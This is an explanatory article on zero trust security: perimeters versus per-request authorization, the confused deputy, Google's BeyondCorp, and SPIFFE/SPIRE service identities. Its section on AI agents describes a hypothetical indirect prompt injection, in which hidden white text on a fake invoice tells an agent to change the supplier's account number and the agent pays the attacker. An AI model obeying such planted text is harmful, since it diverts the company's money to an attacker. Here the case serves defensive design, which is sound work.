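# Zero trust and per-request authorization for software services and AI agents

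## Perimeters, identities and access decisions: the basic terms

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that does not trust a request just because of where it comes from. A computer on a company's own network has to show who is using it and for what, just as a computer in a café would, and written rules determine whether the request is allowed. The approach developed in opposition to the perimeter, a boundary, usually a firewall, within which a company trusts computers more than it trusts those outside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate access decisions, request by request, on a network that the defenders treat as already compromised. Each decision should grant only the access that the task needs, a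 principle that security engineers call least privilege.

Suppose a clerk named Ana approves suppliers' invoices at a company. She works in a program called "invoices", which stores the bills. When she approves one, invoices sends a request to a second program, "payments", which moves money out of the company's bank account. Both are services, meaning programs that run all the time and answer requests from people or other programs. Ana never deals with payments directly. Most of the difficulties in this field arise because one service calls another on a person's behalf, as invoices does for Ana.

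### Who is asking, and may they do this?

Ana authenticates each morning by signing in with a password and a code from her phone. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms describes authentication as proving that you possess and control something the system has tied to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. Authorization is the decision to grant access. Software usually bases this decision on its records about the person or program asking, such as Ana's job or the state of her laptop.

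Knowing who is making a request does not settle whether to allow it. If a company lets Ana approve invoices of up to 10,000 dollars and she tries to approve one for 42,000, her request is refused even though nobody doubts who she is. Access can also be granted without knowing who is asking. A cinema ticket, for example, has no name on it and admits whoever holds it, and computer systems make heavy use of tickets of this kind.

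The payments service can verify that its caller is the invoices service without any information about whether the call is on behalf of Ana, her manager or nobody at all. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains sign-in standards, frames the authorization question for an AI agent in a way that suits any service: may this agent perform this action, on behalf of this party, at this time? Authentication identifies the agent and the party but doesn't determine whether the action is allowed.

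The subject is whoever or whatever asks for access. Rose and colleagues use the word for end users, applications and other non-human entities, but the glossary in NIST's digital identity guidelines limits it to people. The official US term for a subject that is not a person is non-person entity. NIST's *non-person entity (NPE)* entry covers hardware, software and organizations, provided that they have a digital identity and act in cyberspace. Ana, her laptop and the invoices service are all subjects, and the laptop and the service are non-person entities.

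### One payment on two networks

Suppose first that the company relies on a perimeter. Ana is working from home, so her laptop connects to a gateway at the edge of the company network. The gateway checks her password and code and lets the laptop in. She opens the invoices service and approves a bill of 4,200 dollars from a paper supplier. The invoices service sends the payments service a message with an amount and an account number. The payments service transfers the money because the message came from an internal address, and only the company's own machines have internal addresses. The gateway's check was the only one, and it happened before anyone requested a payment.

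Suppose an attacker has taken over the machine that runs the office printers. That machine also has an internal address, so if it sends payments the same message with a different account number, payments will transfer the money. Security engineers call this spread from one internal machine to others lateral movement, and Rose and colleagues count it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. They write that perimeter firewalls block attackers from the internet but are less useful against attacks from inside, and cannot protect remote workers or cloud services outside the perimeter.

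Rose and colleagues compare the inside of such a network to an airport. Passengers go through one security checkpoint and then move among the gates, where everyone trusts everyone else to the level of that check. They call an area like this an implicit trust zone. A checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who have passed it, so making the checks more specific requires moving them closer to whatever needs protection, which shrinks the zone behind them. In the perimeter version of Ana's company, the zone is the entire internal network. Few real networks have so few internal checks (payments would probably require its own password), and Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to run a mixture of perimeter and zero trust for some time.

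Per-request authorization handles the same payment differently. Ana approves the bill for 4,200 dollars. The invoices service connects to the payments service and proves its identity. Its request specifies a payment, the amount, the supplier and the user, and includes evidence that Ana has signed in. Before the request reaches the code that moves money, software in its path stops it and passes these details to another component, which checks them against the company's rules. The request is allowed because the invoices service may request payments, Ana may approve invoices, 4,200 dollars is below her limit and the supplier is on the books. A minute later, the invoices service sends another request for Ana, this time for 42,000 dollars. This request is refused because the amount is above her limit, even though the service and the user are the same. The hijacked printer machine cannot make a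 payment because it cannot prove that it is the invoices service.

The policy decision point compares the request with the rules. The policy enforcement point is the software in the request's path that lets it through or blocks it. The two may run in one program or on different continents, and NIST's fuller model divides the decision point further, but their roles stay the same.

A service can check each of Ana's requests without asking for her password every time. Rose and colleagues allow the requester to have been evaluated "sometime recently", and leave it to the organization's policy when to repeat the evaluation. But they say that access to one resource must not automatically give access to another. Ana's right to open invoices therefore gives her no right to open payments, even if the two services run on the same machine.

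### Keys, certificates and tokens

Invoices proves its name with a pair of very large, mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it may show to anyone. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature, but it is impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

A signature alone shows only that the signer holds some private key. To connect the key with a name, the company runs a certificate authority, a service that issues and signs certificates, which are short digital documents containing a name and a public key. When invoices connects to payments, it presents a certificate for the name "invoices". Payments verifies the authority's signature with a public key that the company installed there in advance. Invoices then signs fresh data from the opening of this connection,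 and payments verifies that signature with the public key in the certificate. An attacker who copies the certificate can't impersonate invoices, because the second step requires the private key, which never crosses the network. Zero trust between services generally requires both ends to prove their identity this way, whereas on the ordinary web only the website has to.

After checking Ana's password and code, the sign-in system issues a token as evidence that she signed in. The token is a string of characters that her browser sends with each request and that the invoices service can pass on to the payments service. Most tokens today are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the specification for using them on the web, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without proving that it holds a cryptographic key. If a programmer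 carelessly writes Ana's token to a log file, anyone who reads the log can act as Ana until the token expires.

API keys, the fixed passwords that programs often use to call one another, have the same weakness. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on identity for AI agents, neither static API keys nor bearer tokens prove identity, and both are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. API keys also tend to give access to everything a service offers, whereas a token can carry some limits on its use.

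Even a token that hasn't been stolen doesn't prove that the user approved a particular request. When the payments service receives Ana's token from the invoices service, the token is evidence that she signed in recently and that the invoices service holds it, but not that she looked at this bill and approved this amount. To treat the payment as approved, the payments service depends on the invoices service having behaved correctly.

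### The confused deputy

Suppose the company has set up only half of the checks. The payments service verifies that the caller is the invoices service, and its rules let invoices pay anyone, since invoices handles every supplier. A trainee in Ana's department may type in bills but may not approve them. He discovers that when he corrects a supplier's details, invoices automatically resends any failed payment to whatever account number the form now contains. He enters a friend's account number and saves the form. Invoices calls payments, presents a genuine certificate and requests a payment of a kind it is allowed to request, so payments sends the money to the friend's account.

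The trainee had no authority to pay, but he was able to direct a program that did, without stealing a key or impersonating anyone. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it for them.

The name "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* calls it "a nearly true story". Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging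 notes. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, its customer and its operators, and could not keep them apart. It was supposed to use the customer's authority to write the debugging notes and its own to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify this to the operating system. Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious fixes. A rule against writing to the billing file would leave other sensitive files in that directory exposed, and a rule against writing to the directory would block people with a legitimate reason to do so. Tymshare did add a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they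 contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy favoured the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file, but he could not give it one for the billing file unless he had the right to write there. He thought that lists of who may do what could not solve the problem, though he left the proof to the reader.

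That conclusion is awkward for per-request authorization, which mostly works by checking rules about who may do what. The full set of checks does stop the trainee. If the payments service requires a user as well as a caller, the invoices service has to attach the trainee's token to the request, and the request is refused because the trainee may not approve payments. But this works only if invoices attaches the right person's authority to each request. Invoices also pays the rent on the first of every month without a user's request, so it needs some authority of its own. If a flaw led it to use that authority for the trainee's request, the company would have the same problem Tymshare had.

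### A caller that acts on what it reads

Suppose the company now hands the invoices work to an AI agent. An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, written for NIST by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), describes agents as systems capable of making decisions and taking action "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". Newer US documents use the same definition under another name. A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains, and the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now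 uses the term "SI agents".

To move money, the model has to produce a tool call. This is text in a fixed format that names a tool, such as payments, and fills in details like the amount (4,200 dollars) and the account. Ordinary software around the model reads the call, sends the request to payments and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to choose its next step. One instruction from Ana may lead to dozens of tool calls to read her mailbox, open attachments, look up orders and pay.

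Ana's instruction has also changed. When she clicked "approve" beside a bill, the click clearly recorded what she wanted. South points out that agents take their instructions from material without such a signal, such as a scanned invoice that a user uploads along with a voice command. If Ana tells the agent to "pay whatever is due this week", it has to work out which bills she meant.

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an AI agent reads and that the agent treats as instructions. SC Media's *6 ways teams can leverage zero-trust to manage AI agents*, a trade-press commentary, attributes the problem to agents' inability to tell instructions from data, which means an agent can treat a hidden line in an email or on a web page as a command. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text to the agent, and indirect when the agent fetches something that contains it.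 Developers can tell the model to ignore such text, but a persuasive enough passage can override the warning, and Biometric Update quotes NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

Someone posing as the paper supplier sends Ana's company a bill for $4,200. White text on the bill's white background states that the supplier has changed banks and instructs the agent to update the account number before paying. The agent updates the number and calls the payments service. The agent's certificate and Ana's token are both genuine. Ana is allowed to approve invoices, the supplier is in the company's records, and the amount is below her limit.

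Here the agent is a confused deputy, though a less predictable one than Tymshare's compiler. A programmer could read the compiler's code and find every place where it wrote to a file, but nobody can list in advance the sentences that will redirect a language model. NIST also warns that agents can try to use unexpected tools or data even without an attacker's help. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry how zero trust principles might apply to agents, and how to set least privilege for a program whose actions nobody can fully predict when they deploy it. Both answers depend on whether checking every request still protects the company when what the caller has just read affects its behaviour.

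## From the company firewall to BeyondCorp, 2004 to 2018

Engineers had doubts about the company firewall almost from the start. In 1990 Bill Cheswick, who had set up the gateway between AT&T's private network and the early internet, wrote that it made "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023), a history based partly on interviews, describes similar doubts at a 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design. People there feared that firewalls would give companies a false sense of security and lead them to neglect the machines inside. Companies installed firewalls anyway, because guarding one gateway was less work than securing thousands of different computers.

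Over time, the gateway became a lot of work too. Paul Simmonds, a former head of security at the drug company AstraZeneca, told Spencer and Pizio that in the 1990s the company had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 undocumented firewall rules. Outsiders also needed access. Oil companies took in data from survey firms and had employees working on other companies' premises, so it was no longer clear which systems were inside the perimeter.

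### The Jericho Forum, black core and the name "zero trust"

Simmonds and other security chiefs from companies such as Royal Mail, BP and Standard Chartered Bank formed a pressure group, the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell down. Howells's *World without frontiers* dates its official founding to January 2004, after some months of informal meetings. Its members campaigned for "de-perimeterization", a word they used both for something that had already happened to their networks and for the kind of security they wanted in response.

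The word came from a 2001 paper by Jon Measham of Royal Mail, who compared computer security to cash canisters that spray ink on the banknotes inside when forced open. Since stained notes are worthless to a thief, the bank can keep its money in lighter machines in more places. The forum's members concluded that a company should protect each asset directly and shrink the perimeter until it enclosed only that asset. Rose and colleagues later made much the same argument for shrinking the implicit trust zone.

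The forum's members had large budgets and told vendors what they would buy. According to Information Age's *The Jericho Forum’s demolition framework*, the group had attracted a great deal of attention after four years but made slow practical progress. It closed in October 2013, when Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced for its host, The Open Group, that the job was done because the whole industry now accepted de-perimeterization as a fact. Google had not yet published its first account of running a company on that idea.

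The US Department of Defense reached similar ideas because it wanted a worldwide network, the Global Information Grid, that could carry secret data across links in hostile territory. The department's *GIG Architectural Vision* (2007) includes a design with a "black core", black being the military term for encrypted data. Spencer and Pizio describe the design's main principle as end-to-end encryption everywhere, so that secrecy doesn't depend on who controls the links in between. The plan was still tentative two years later, when Defense One's *Building a protective black core for the Global Information Grid* (2009) reported that several technical and organizational problems remained. Rose and colleagues count both black core and the Jericho Forum among the forerunners of zero trust.

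John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, introduced the name "zero trust" in a pair of papers in 2010. He objected that existing networks trusted all the traffic inside them. In his model, the network denies access by default and monitors everything, and users and programs have to prove themselves for each task. Spencer and Pizio find little technically new in the papers, and Kindervag credited the Jericho Forum in a footnote. He also wrote that his generation of engineers had wanted a network with a "chewy centre", although Cheswick had coined the phrase as a warning. The Jericho Forum had told vendors what companies wanted, but in Spencer and Pizio's account, the name "zero trust" gave vendors a way to sell it.

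### Google's reasons for leaving the internal network

Google built BeyondCorp so that its employees could use internal programs from any network. It was meant to replace the virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that puts a remote laptop on the company's internal network. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a page about BeyondCorp by the security vendor ScaleFT, traces the project to Operation Aurora, a series of intrusions into Google and other companies in 2009.

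Ward and Beyer (2014) do not name the attack in *BeyondCorp*, the first of six papers that Google staff wrote about the system for the magazine *;login:*. They write only that Google's experience had shown that faith in the internal network was misplaced. The project's timing at least fits the attack. When the sixth paper appeared (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018), King had worked on BeyondCorp for seven years, so the project was under way by about 2011.

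### The parts of BeyondCorp

Only a managed device, which the company bought and looks after, can reach Google's internal applications. Each managed laptop has its own certificate. The matching private key is ideally stored in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that prevents software from copying the key. To receive a certificate, a laptop must have a correct entry in the company's inventory. The certificate identifies the laptop so that other parts of the system can look up what the company knows about it, but Ward and Beyer stress that it doesn't grant access by itself.

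The device inventory service holds that knowledge. According to the second *BeyondCorp* paper (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), it combines reports from more than 15 sources and typically handles about three million changes a day. Software supplies some of the data, such as the operating system version and the result of the last security scan. Staff enter the rest by hand, such as the name of the laptop's owner.

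A program called the Trust Inferer reads these records and assigns each device to a trust tier. To reach a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, the latest security patches, working management software and records that agree with one another. Each application requires a minimum tier. The Trust Inferer reassesses a device when its state changes or it stops reporting, so a laptop cannot keep a high tier on the basis of old records. Devices in higher tiers have to confirm more often that their user is present, which gives Google a reason not to put every laptop in the top tier.

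The single sign-on system checks the user's password and second factor against a database linked to the personnel records, then issues a short-lived token. The access proxy is the policy enforcement point. It is on the public internet, and every request to the internal web applications goes through it. The access control engine is the policy decision point, and allows or denies each request.

### Ana's request from a café

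Suppose Ana's company has copied Google's system, and she wants to approve the paper supplier's bill from a café. The café's Wi-Fi shows a login page before it lets anyone online. That page stops the BeyondCorp extension in her browser from downloading the routing rules that send her requests to the access proxy. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that the extension tests for this by requesting a web page that is always empty. If anything else comes back, the extension assumes that a login page is blocking it and tells the user to switch the extension off for a moment. Ana does so and logs in to the Wi-Fi, and the extension then downloads its rules.

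Ana opens invoices. The internet's public address directory lists the access proxy under that name, so her browser connects there. Her laptop presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The proxy has no token for her yet, so it redirects her browser to the sign-on system. She enters her password and the code from her phone, and her browser returns to the proxy with a token.

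The access control engine now checks that Ana belongs to the right group, that her own trust level is high enough, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that its tier meets the minimum for invoices. Ward and Beyer's example rule for a finance application admits full-time and part-time employees in the finance operations group who use managed non-engineering devices. After Ana passes the engine's checks, the proxy logs the request, removes her credential from it and forwards it to invoices over an encrypted connection on which the two have authenticated each other. When she clicks "approve", the engine repeats its checks without making her sign in again.

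The engine doesn't check the amount on the bill. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) recommends that the proxy enforce broad company rules and leave finer ones to the application, which can interpret its own data. If Ana tries to approve a bill for 42,000 dollars, the proxy will let her request through, as it did the one for 4,200 dollars, and the application has to enforce her limit.

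### The same request after a missed update

Ana comes back to the café from holiday with a laptop that has missed a security patch. If the patch is not critical, the system King and colleagues describe gives her a grace period before reducing her access. If she doesn't install it in time, the laptop may drop to an intermediate tier, where only some business applications open. If the patch is critical, the laptop may reach only the services that can repair it.

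Ana's laptop is missing a critical patch. The inventory service records this, and the Trust Inferer lowers the laptop's tier. Osborn and colleagues report that such a change typically reaches the proxies in less than a second, although it can take several minutes when the inventory has to poll another system. Ana's password and certificate are still valid, but the engine refuses her request because the laptop's tier is now below the minimum for invoices.

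She sees an error page with a button that leads to a help portal. The portal repeats the request, finds the condition that failed and shows her how to fix it. Her laptop can still reach part of the company's software store, so she installs the patch from there. The laptop then reports its new state, and the Trust Inferer restores its tier.

Google needed this portal because its proxy was issuing about 12 million refusals a day for web traffic alone, and even an experienced engineer could take several minutes to explain one. Explanations also help attackers by revealing the rules, so Escobedo and colleagues give less detail to some users and devices, and send some people to the help desk instead.

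Google could also apply a new restriction to every laptop at once. When its engineers learned of a flaw in plugins shipped with Chrome, they wrote a rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions. Cittadini and colleagues report that the rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

### Moving the company to the new network

Google's engineers considered closing off the old network one server at a time, but rejected this because it would be hard to coordinate and could disrupt people's work (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017, *Migrating to BeyondCorp*). Instead they built a second network in its final form and moved devices to it. This unprivileged network is inside Google's buildings but gives a laptop access only to the internet, a few basic services and the gateways to internal applications. When a laptop connects in the office, a server checks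 its certificate and assigns it to the unprivileged network. The server sends devices it doesn't recognize to a guest network or one for repairs. Introducing this check everywhere took years.

Before moving anyone to the new network, Google had to find out which programs would stop working. Engineers sampled the traffic at every network switch in the company, listed the connections that the new network's rules would block, and traced them to particular programs and people. They also found services still running that had supposedly been shut down.

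Next they installed a simulator on employees' computers. In logging mode, it recorded traffic that the new network would have blocked but let it through. In enforcement mode, it blocked that traffic. According to Ward and Beyer, a user became a candidate when more than 99.9% of their traffic complied with the rules over 30 days, and engineers turned on enforcement for those above 99.99%. Anyone who lost a program they needed could switch back to logging. Thirty successful days under enforcement were a strong signal that the device was ready to move.

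Within a year of starting the automatic process, Google had moved more than half of its devices to the unprivileged network. But new machines still started on the old network, and people using it could adopt more programs that didn't comply. Google therefore made the unprivileged network the default, site by site, for every device except those whose owners needed a program for their jobs that engineers hadn't yet converted.

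Programs that did not run in a browser were the hardest to convert. The access proxy handles HTTP, the protocol that browsers use. Peck and colleagues acknowledge that Google was unusual in preferring browser-based software. Shared network drives used protocols without the encryption and authentication that Google required, so Google moved personal files to local disks with cloud backup and replaced most other shared drives with services such as Google Drive. Some computer-aided design programs relied so heavily on shared drives that they needed their own solution. Other programs opened their own connections to licence servers or could not present a certificate. Engineers wrapped some of this traffic in HTTP and sent some through encrypted tunnels that the proxy authorized.

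Some of these fixes did not check every request. Remote desktop software, which shows the screen of a distant computer, could not tolerate the delay of sending its traffic through the proxy, so the proxy checked only the start of each session. For a few other programs, Google temporarily let traffic from the unprivileged network through without a certificate, because a device had already needed one to join that network. Access to these programs again depended on a check at the network's edge instead of a check on each request.

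Errors in the inventory also caused trouble. One system might list a laptop by its asset number, another by the serial number of its hard drive and a third by its certificate, and the inventory service had to match all three to the same machine. Repair staff moved parts between laptops, and other staff mistyped numbers when new machines arrived, so a single record sometimes contained data about two laptops. Separating them could require someone to read the labels on the hardware. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications. A perimeter doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on identifying individual devices. To catch these mistakes, Google ran made-up device records through the live system and checked that each was assigned to the expected tier.

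Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp at first accounted for 0.8% of the issues that Google's technical support handled, and later for 0.3%. They also say it caused 30% fewer support issues than similar changes at Google, though they don't name those changes.

### How good is the evidence?

Osborn and colleagues believe that BeyondCorp "substantially improved the security posture of Google" without making its systems harder to use, but they give no figures for break-ins before and after its introduction. None of the papers compares employees who had moved with those still on the old network, though for a while Google had large numbers of both. The comparison would have been imperfect, because the people who moved early were those whose work fitted the new system. Google was also patching more of its laptops over the same period, so any fall in break-ins would be hard to attribute to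 the access checks.

Google's staff also had an interest in a good result. Max Saltonstall, who co-wrote five of the six papers, worked for the company's cloud business from 2017. In *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* (2017), he calls BeyondCorp the basis for a product that Google offers its cloud customers. Peck and colleagues write that the productivity gains easily outweighed the cost of building the system, but they call this a rough estimate and don't publish their calculations.

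The papers are much better evidence that a very large company can work this way. King and colleagues cite a Google report of a fleet of a quarter of a million computers, and by May 2020 Google was saying that most of its employees used BeyondCorp every day. The published failures, such as the corrupted records and the 12 million refusals, make these accounts more believable. The failures also suggest what a smaller company would have to deal with, probably with fewer engineers and more software that doesn't run in a browser.

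The case for better security therefore rests mostly on the design. The design stops the hijacked printer machine, which cannot pass as Ana's laptop. But an attacker who controls Ana's own laptop, fully patched and signed in, can pass every check she can. King and colleagues recognize this when they call the company's devices "the new perimeter", and much of their paper is about making laptops harder to take over.

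### Calls that no person makes

Saltonstall describes BeyondCorp as a trust model based on people and devices. This model covers Ana's request to the invoices service, but not the request that invoices then sends to payments. The invoices service has no laptop in the inventory and can't enter a code from a phone. The access proxy accepts some requests without a user, such as those from software that fetches security updates, but it does so by turning off the user check.

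The proxy also removes Ana's credential before it forwards her request, so that the invoices application cannot reuse it. This protects Ana if someone takes over invoices, but it also means that invoices cannot use that credential to show the payments application that she asked for the money to move. Google authenticated the connections between the proxy and the applications with an internal system called LOAS, so an application could trust that the proxy had checked a request. But the six papers set out no rules for what one application may ask of another. Google described its approach to that problem in 2019, under the name BeyondProd. Any company that wanted to check such calls first needed to give each program a name that other machines could verify, as BeyondCorp had done for laptops.

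## SPIFFE and SPIRE: giving services identities without stored secrets, from 2016

The invoices service can prove its name to payments with a certificate and a private key, but someone first has to put the key on the machine where invoices runs. Suppose Ana's company keeps its keys and passwords in a secrets manager, which releases them only to the right programs. Invoices needs a token to use the secrets manager. The system that installs new software could deliver the token, but it also has to sign in to the secrets manager, using a password that an administrator typed into a configuration file. The company could protect that password too, but would then need another credential to retrieve it. Engineers call the first credential in this chain "secret zero".

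*Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020), a book mostly by engineers at technology companies, describes the usual ways of delivering secret zero. An administrator can install it by hand, but this becomes impractical when a cloud platform starts and removes machines all day. A programmer can write it into the source code, but secrets stored there often turn up in public repositories. Replacing a leaked secret is also risky, because every program that uses it has to switch at the same time, and missing one could cause an outage.

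However, the operating system already keeps records of which programs are running and under which accounts, and a cloud provider keeps records of which customer is renting each machine. If a trusted program on the machine can check those records, the invoices service can get its certificate without a password. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is an open standard for workload identities, which are verifiable names for running programs. SPIRE (the SPIFFE Runtime Environment) is open-source software that checks the records and issues the identities.

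### Google's service identities and the 2016 proposal

Google had already solved this problem for its own services with LOAS, the internal system that secured the connections behind BeyondCorp's proxy. LOAS gave each program an identity from the environment it ran in and applied that identity to all the program's network traffic. Google later renamed it Application Layer Transport Security. Netflix built Metatron, which used the cloud provider's records to confirm what software image a machine had started from and then issued certificates to the programs on it. Feldman and colleagues also mention work at Facebook, and take these separate efforts as evidence of how much companies needed such a system and how hard it was to build.

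In 2016 Joe Beda, a co-creator of Kubernetes, proposed a version that any company could use. (Kubernetes is software that starts and manages programs across a group of machines.) Beda wanted to identify a program by querying the operating system's kernel, so the program would not have to present a credential. The identity would not depend on the program's network address. It would go into an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, because most software could already read one. Engineers who had built similar systems at other companies met at Netflix to discuss the proposal and decided to develop a common standard.

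SPIFFE launched officially in late 2017, according to the trade news site DevClass. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a nonprofit that hosts open-source infrastructure projects, accepted SPIFFE and SPIRE on 29 March 2018. It moved them to its "incubating" level on 22 June 2020 and to "graduated", its highest level, in August 2022.

### Names, identity documents and the Workload API

The payments service at Ana's company might have the SPIFFE ID `spiffe://prod.example.com/payments`. Here, `prod.example.com` is the trust domain, which covers all the programs whose identities come from the same authority. The company could run its test systems in a separate trust domain, `staging.example.com`, so that a test copy of payments could not pass for the real one. The path, `/payments`, identifies the program. SPIFFE's core specification lets each company decide what the path means, and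 a company may use a random string.

No central registry exists for trust domain names, so two companies can choose the same one by accident. Each company has its own signing keys, so neither will accept the other's identities, but the duplicate name will prevent them from linking their systems.

A program presents its SPIFFE ID in an identity document called an SVID, which the trust domain's authority signs. An SVID in certificate form also contains a public key. SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* allows exactly one SPIFFE ID per certificate and requires recipients to reject a certificate with more than one, since a second ID would complicate access rules and logs. The invoices service presents its certificate when it opens a mutual TLS connection to the payments service. The connection is encrypted, and each service proves that it holds the private key matching the public key in its certificate.

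The document can also be a signed token, called a *JWT-SVID*, which must contain the program's SPIFFE ID, an expiry time and an audience (the service that should accept it). A token is useful when a proxy between invoices and payments ends one encrypted connection and opens another, because payments then receives only the proxy's certificate. But it is a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can use, so SPIFFE advises using certificates wherever possible.

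Programs collect their documents from the Workload API, a connection point that only software on the same machine can reach. Invoices connects and requests its identity without giving a name or a password. The SPIFFE specification doesn't allow the API to ask callers for credentials, so the software behind it must find out which program is calling. A password for connecting to the API would be another secret zero.

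### How invoices gets its certificate

In SPIRE, a central server holds the signing keys and the list of identities, and a SPIRE agent on each machine provides the Workload API there. SPIRE agents are ordinary software, not AI agents.

Suppose Ana's company runs its services in Kubernetes on machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its administrators have tagged some of these machines "finance" in their AWS account. They start with a registration entry on the SPIRE server that gives every machine with this tag a shared group name. They then add an entry for invoices:

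| Part of the entry | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Parent ID | `spiffe://prod.example.com/finance-machines` | Only SPIRE agents on the finance machines can obtain this identity |
| SPIFFE ID | `spiffe://prod.example.com/invoices` | The name to issue |
| Selectors | `k8s:ns:finance` and `k8s:sa:invoices` | The program must be in the Kubernetes namespace "finance" and run under the service account "invoices" |

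A namespace is a named section of a Kubernetes installation, and a service account is an account for a program rather than a person. Selectors are the properties a machine or program must have to receive an identity. None of the values in the entry are secret, so the company can store them with its other configuration files.

When a new finance machine starts, its SPIRE agent has to prove to the server which machine it is on, a step called node attestation. AWS gives the agent a signed identity document that only that machine can get, and the agent sends it to the server. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the server validates the document with AWS and retrieves further details, such as the machine's tags. The server then issues the agent its own certificate, which the agent uses whenever it contacts the server again.

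On a machine the company owns, a Trusted Platform Module can replace the AWS document. The server encrypts a challenge that only this chip can decrypt. If no platform or chip can identify the machine, an administrator can generate a join token on the server and give it to the agent. The join token is a secret zero, but it expires once the agent uses it.

The agent now downloads the registration entries that apply to its machine. For each entry, it creates a private key and asks the server to sign the matching public key. The server returns certificates that last one hour, and the agent keeps them in memory.

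Kubernetes then starts invoices on the machine, and invoices connects to the Workload API. The agent begins workload attestation by getting the connecting program's process ID from the kernel. It uses this ID to look up the program with the kubelet, the Kubernetes component that manages programs on that machine. The kubelet returns the namespace "finance" and the service account "invoices". These match both selectors in the entry, so the agent gives invoices its certificate and private key, along with a trust bundle containing the public keys that invoices needs to verify other services.

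An intruder with an ordinary account on the machine can run a program outside Kubernetes and connect it to the Workload API. But the kubelet has no record of that program, so the agent finds no matching entry and refuses the request.

### Renewing certificates and linking companies

Identra's *What is SPIFFE?*, a vendor's glossary page, gives SPIRE's default lifetimes as one hour for certificates and five minutes for tokens. The invoices service keeps its connection to the Workload API open, and the agent sends it a new certificate and key before the old ones expire, so nobody has to restart the service or remember a renewal date.

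If the certificate expires at 10:00 and an attacker copies it and its private key at 9:50, the copy works for ten minutes. But if the attacker still controls the invoices program at 10:00, the SPIRE agent will already have given that program a new certificate.

Short lifetimes also make the company more dependent on the SPIRE server. If the server fails, agents can keep handing out certificates from memory, but with a one-hour lifetime those certificates start to expire within the hour. Longer lifetimes would give administrators more time to repair the server, but would also let thieves use stolen credentials for longer. Outdated information would also remain in use longer. If a document records that a program belongs to a certain team, other services may keep relying on that record until the document expires, even if the program has moved to another team.

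The payments service also has to connect to a service at the company's bank, which has its own trust domain and signing keys. In SPIFFE, linking two trust domains is called federation. The company's administrators configure their SPIRE server with the name of the bank's trust domain and the address where the bank publishes its trust bundle. The server fetches the bundle regularly, and payments receives it through the Workload API. When the bank's service presents a certificate, payments checks it only against the bank's keys. The bank does the same with the company's keys, and neither company sends the other a secret.

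Federation lets payments verify the names of the bank's programs, but it doesn't guarantee that everything in the bank's documents is true. SPIFFE's core specification gives the example of a document stating that a customer has signed in. A company may rely on such a statement from its own systems, but an attacker who has taken over its partner's systems can issue documents stating that any customer has signed in.

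### What a valid certificate proves

When the payments service verifies the certificate from the invoices service, it confirms that the caller holds the private key for the name in the certificate. If SPIRE is working properly, the agent gave that certificate to a program that was running on a finance machine and matched the selectors at the time.

None of this shows that the program is running code the company has reviewed, a problem Google addressed with BeyondProd. It also doesn't show on whose behalf invoices is making the request. When the trainee tricked invoices into paying his friend, the service presented a genuine certificate, and SPIRE would have issued the same one.

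Someone who takes over a SPIRE agent can obtain every identity that the agent manages. Feldman and colleagues describe surviving the takeover of a machine as an explicit design goal of SPIRE, so an agent can obtain only the identities registered for its own machine. If the payments service runs on other machines and its entry names only those machines, an attacker on the invoices machine can't get the payments certificate. Feldman and colleagues therefore advise companies to restrict each entry to as few machines as possible.

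The agent also depends on the kernel and the kubelet for information about a program. An attacker who controls the kernel can falsify that information, so checking more selectors would not help. Machine attestation has a related gap, because a Trusted Platform Module identifies the connecting machine but does not show whether someone has tampered with its software. Companies can add separate tools that measure the machine's software before SPIRE issues an identity.

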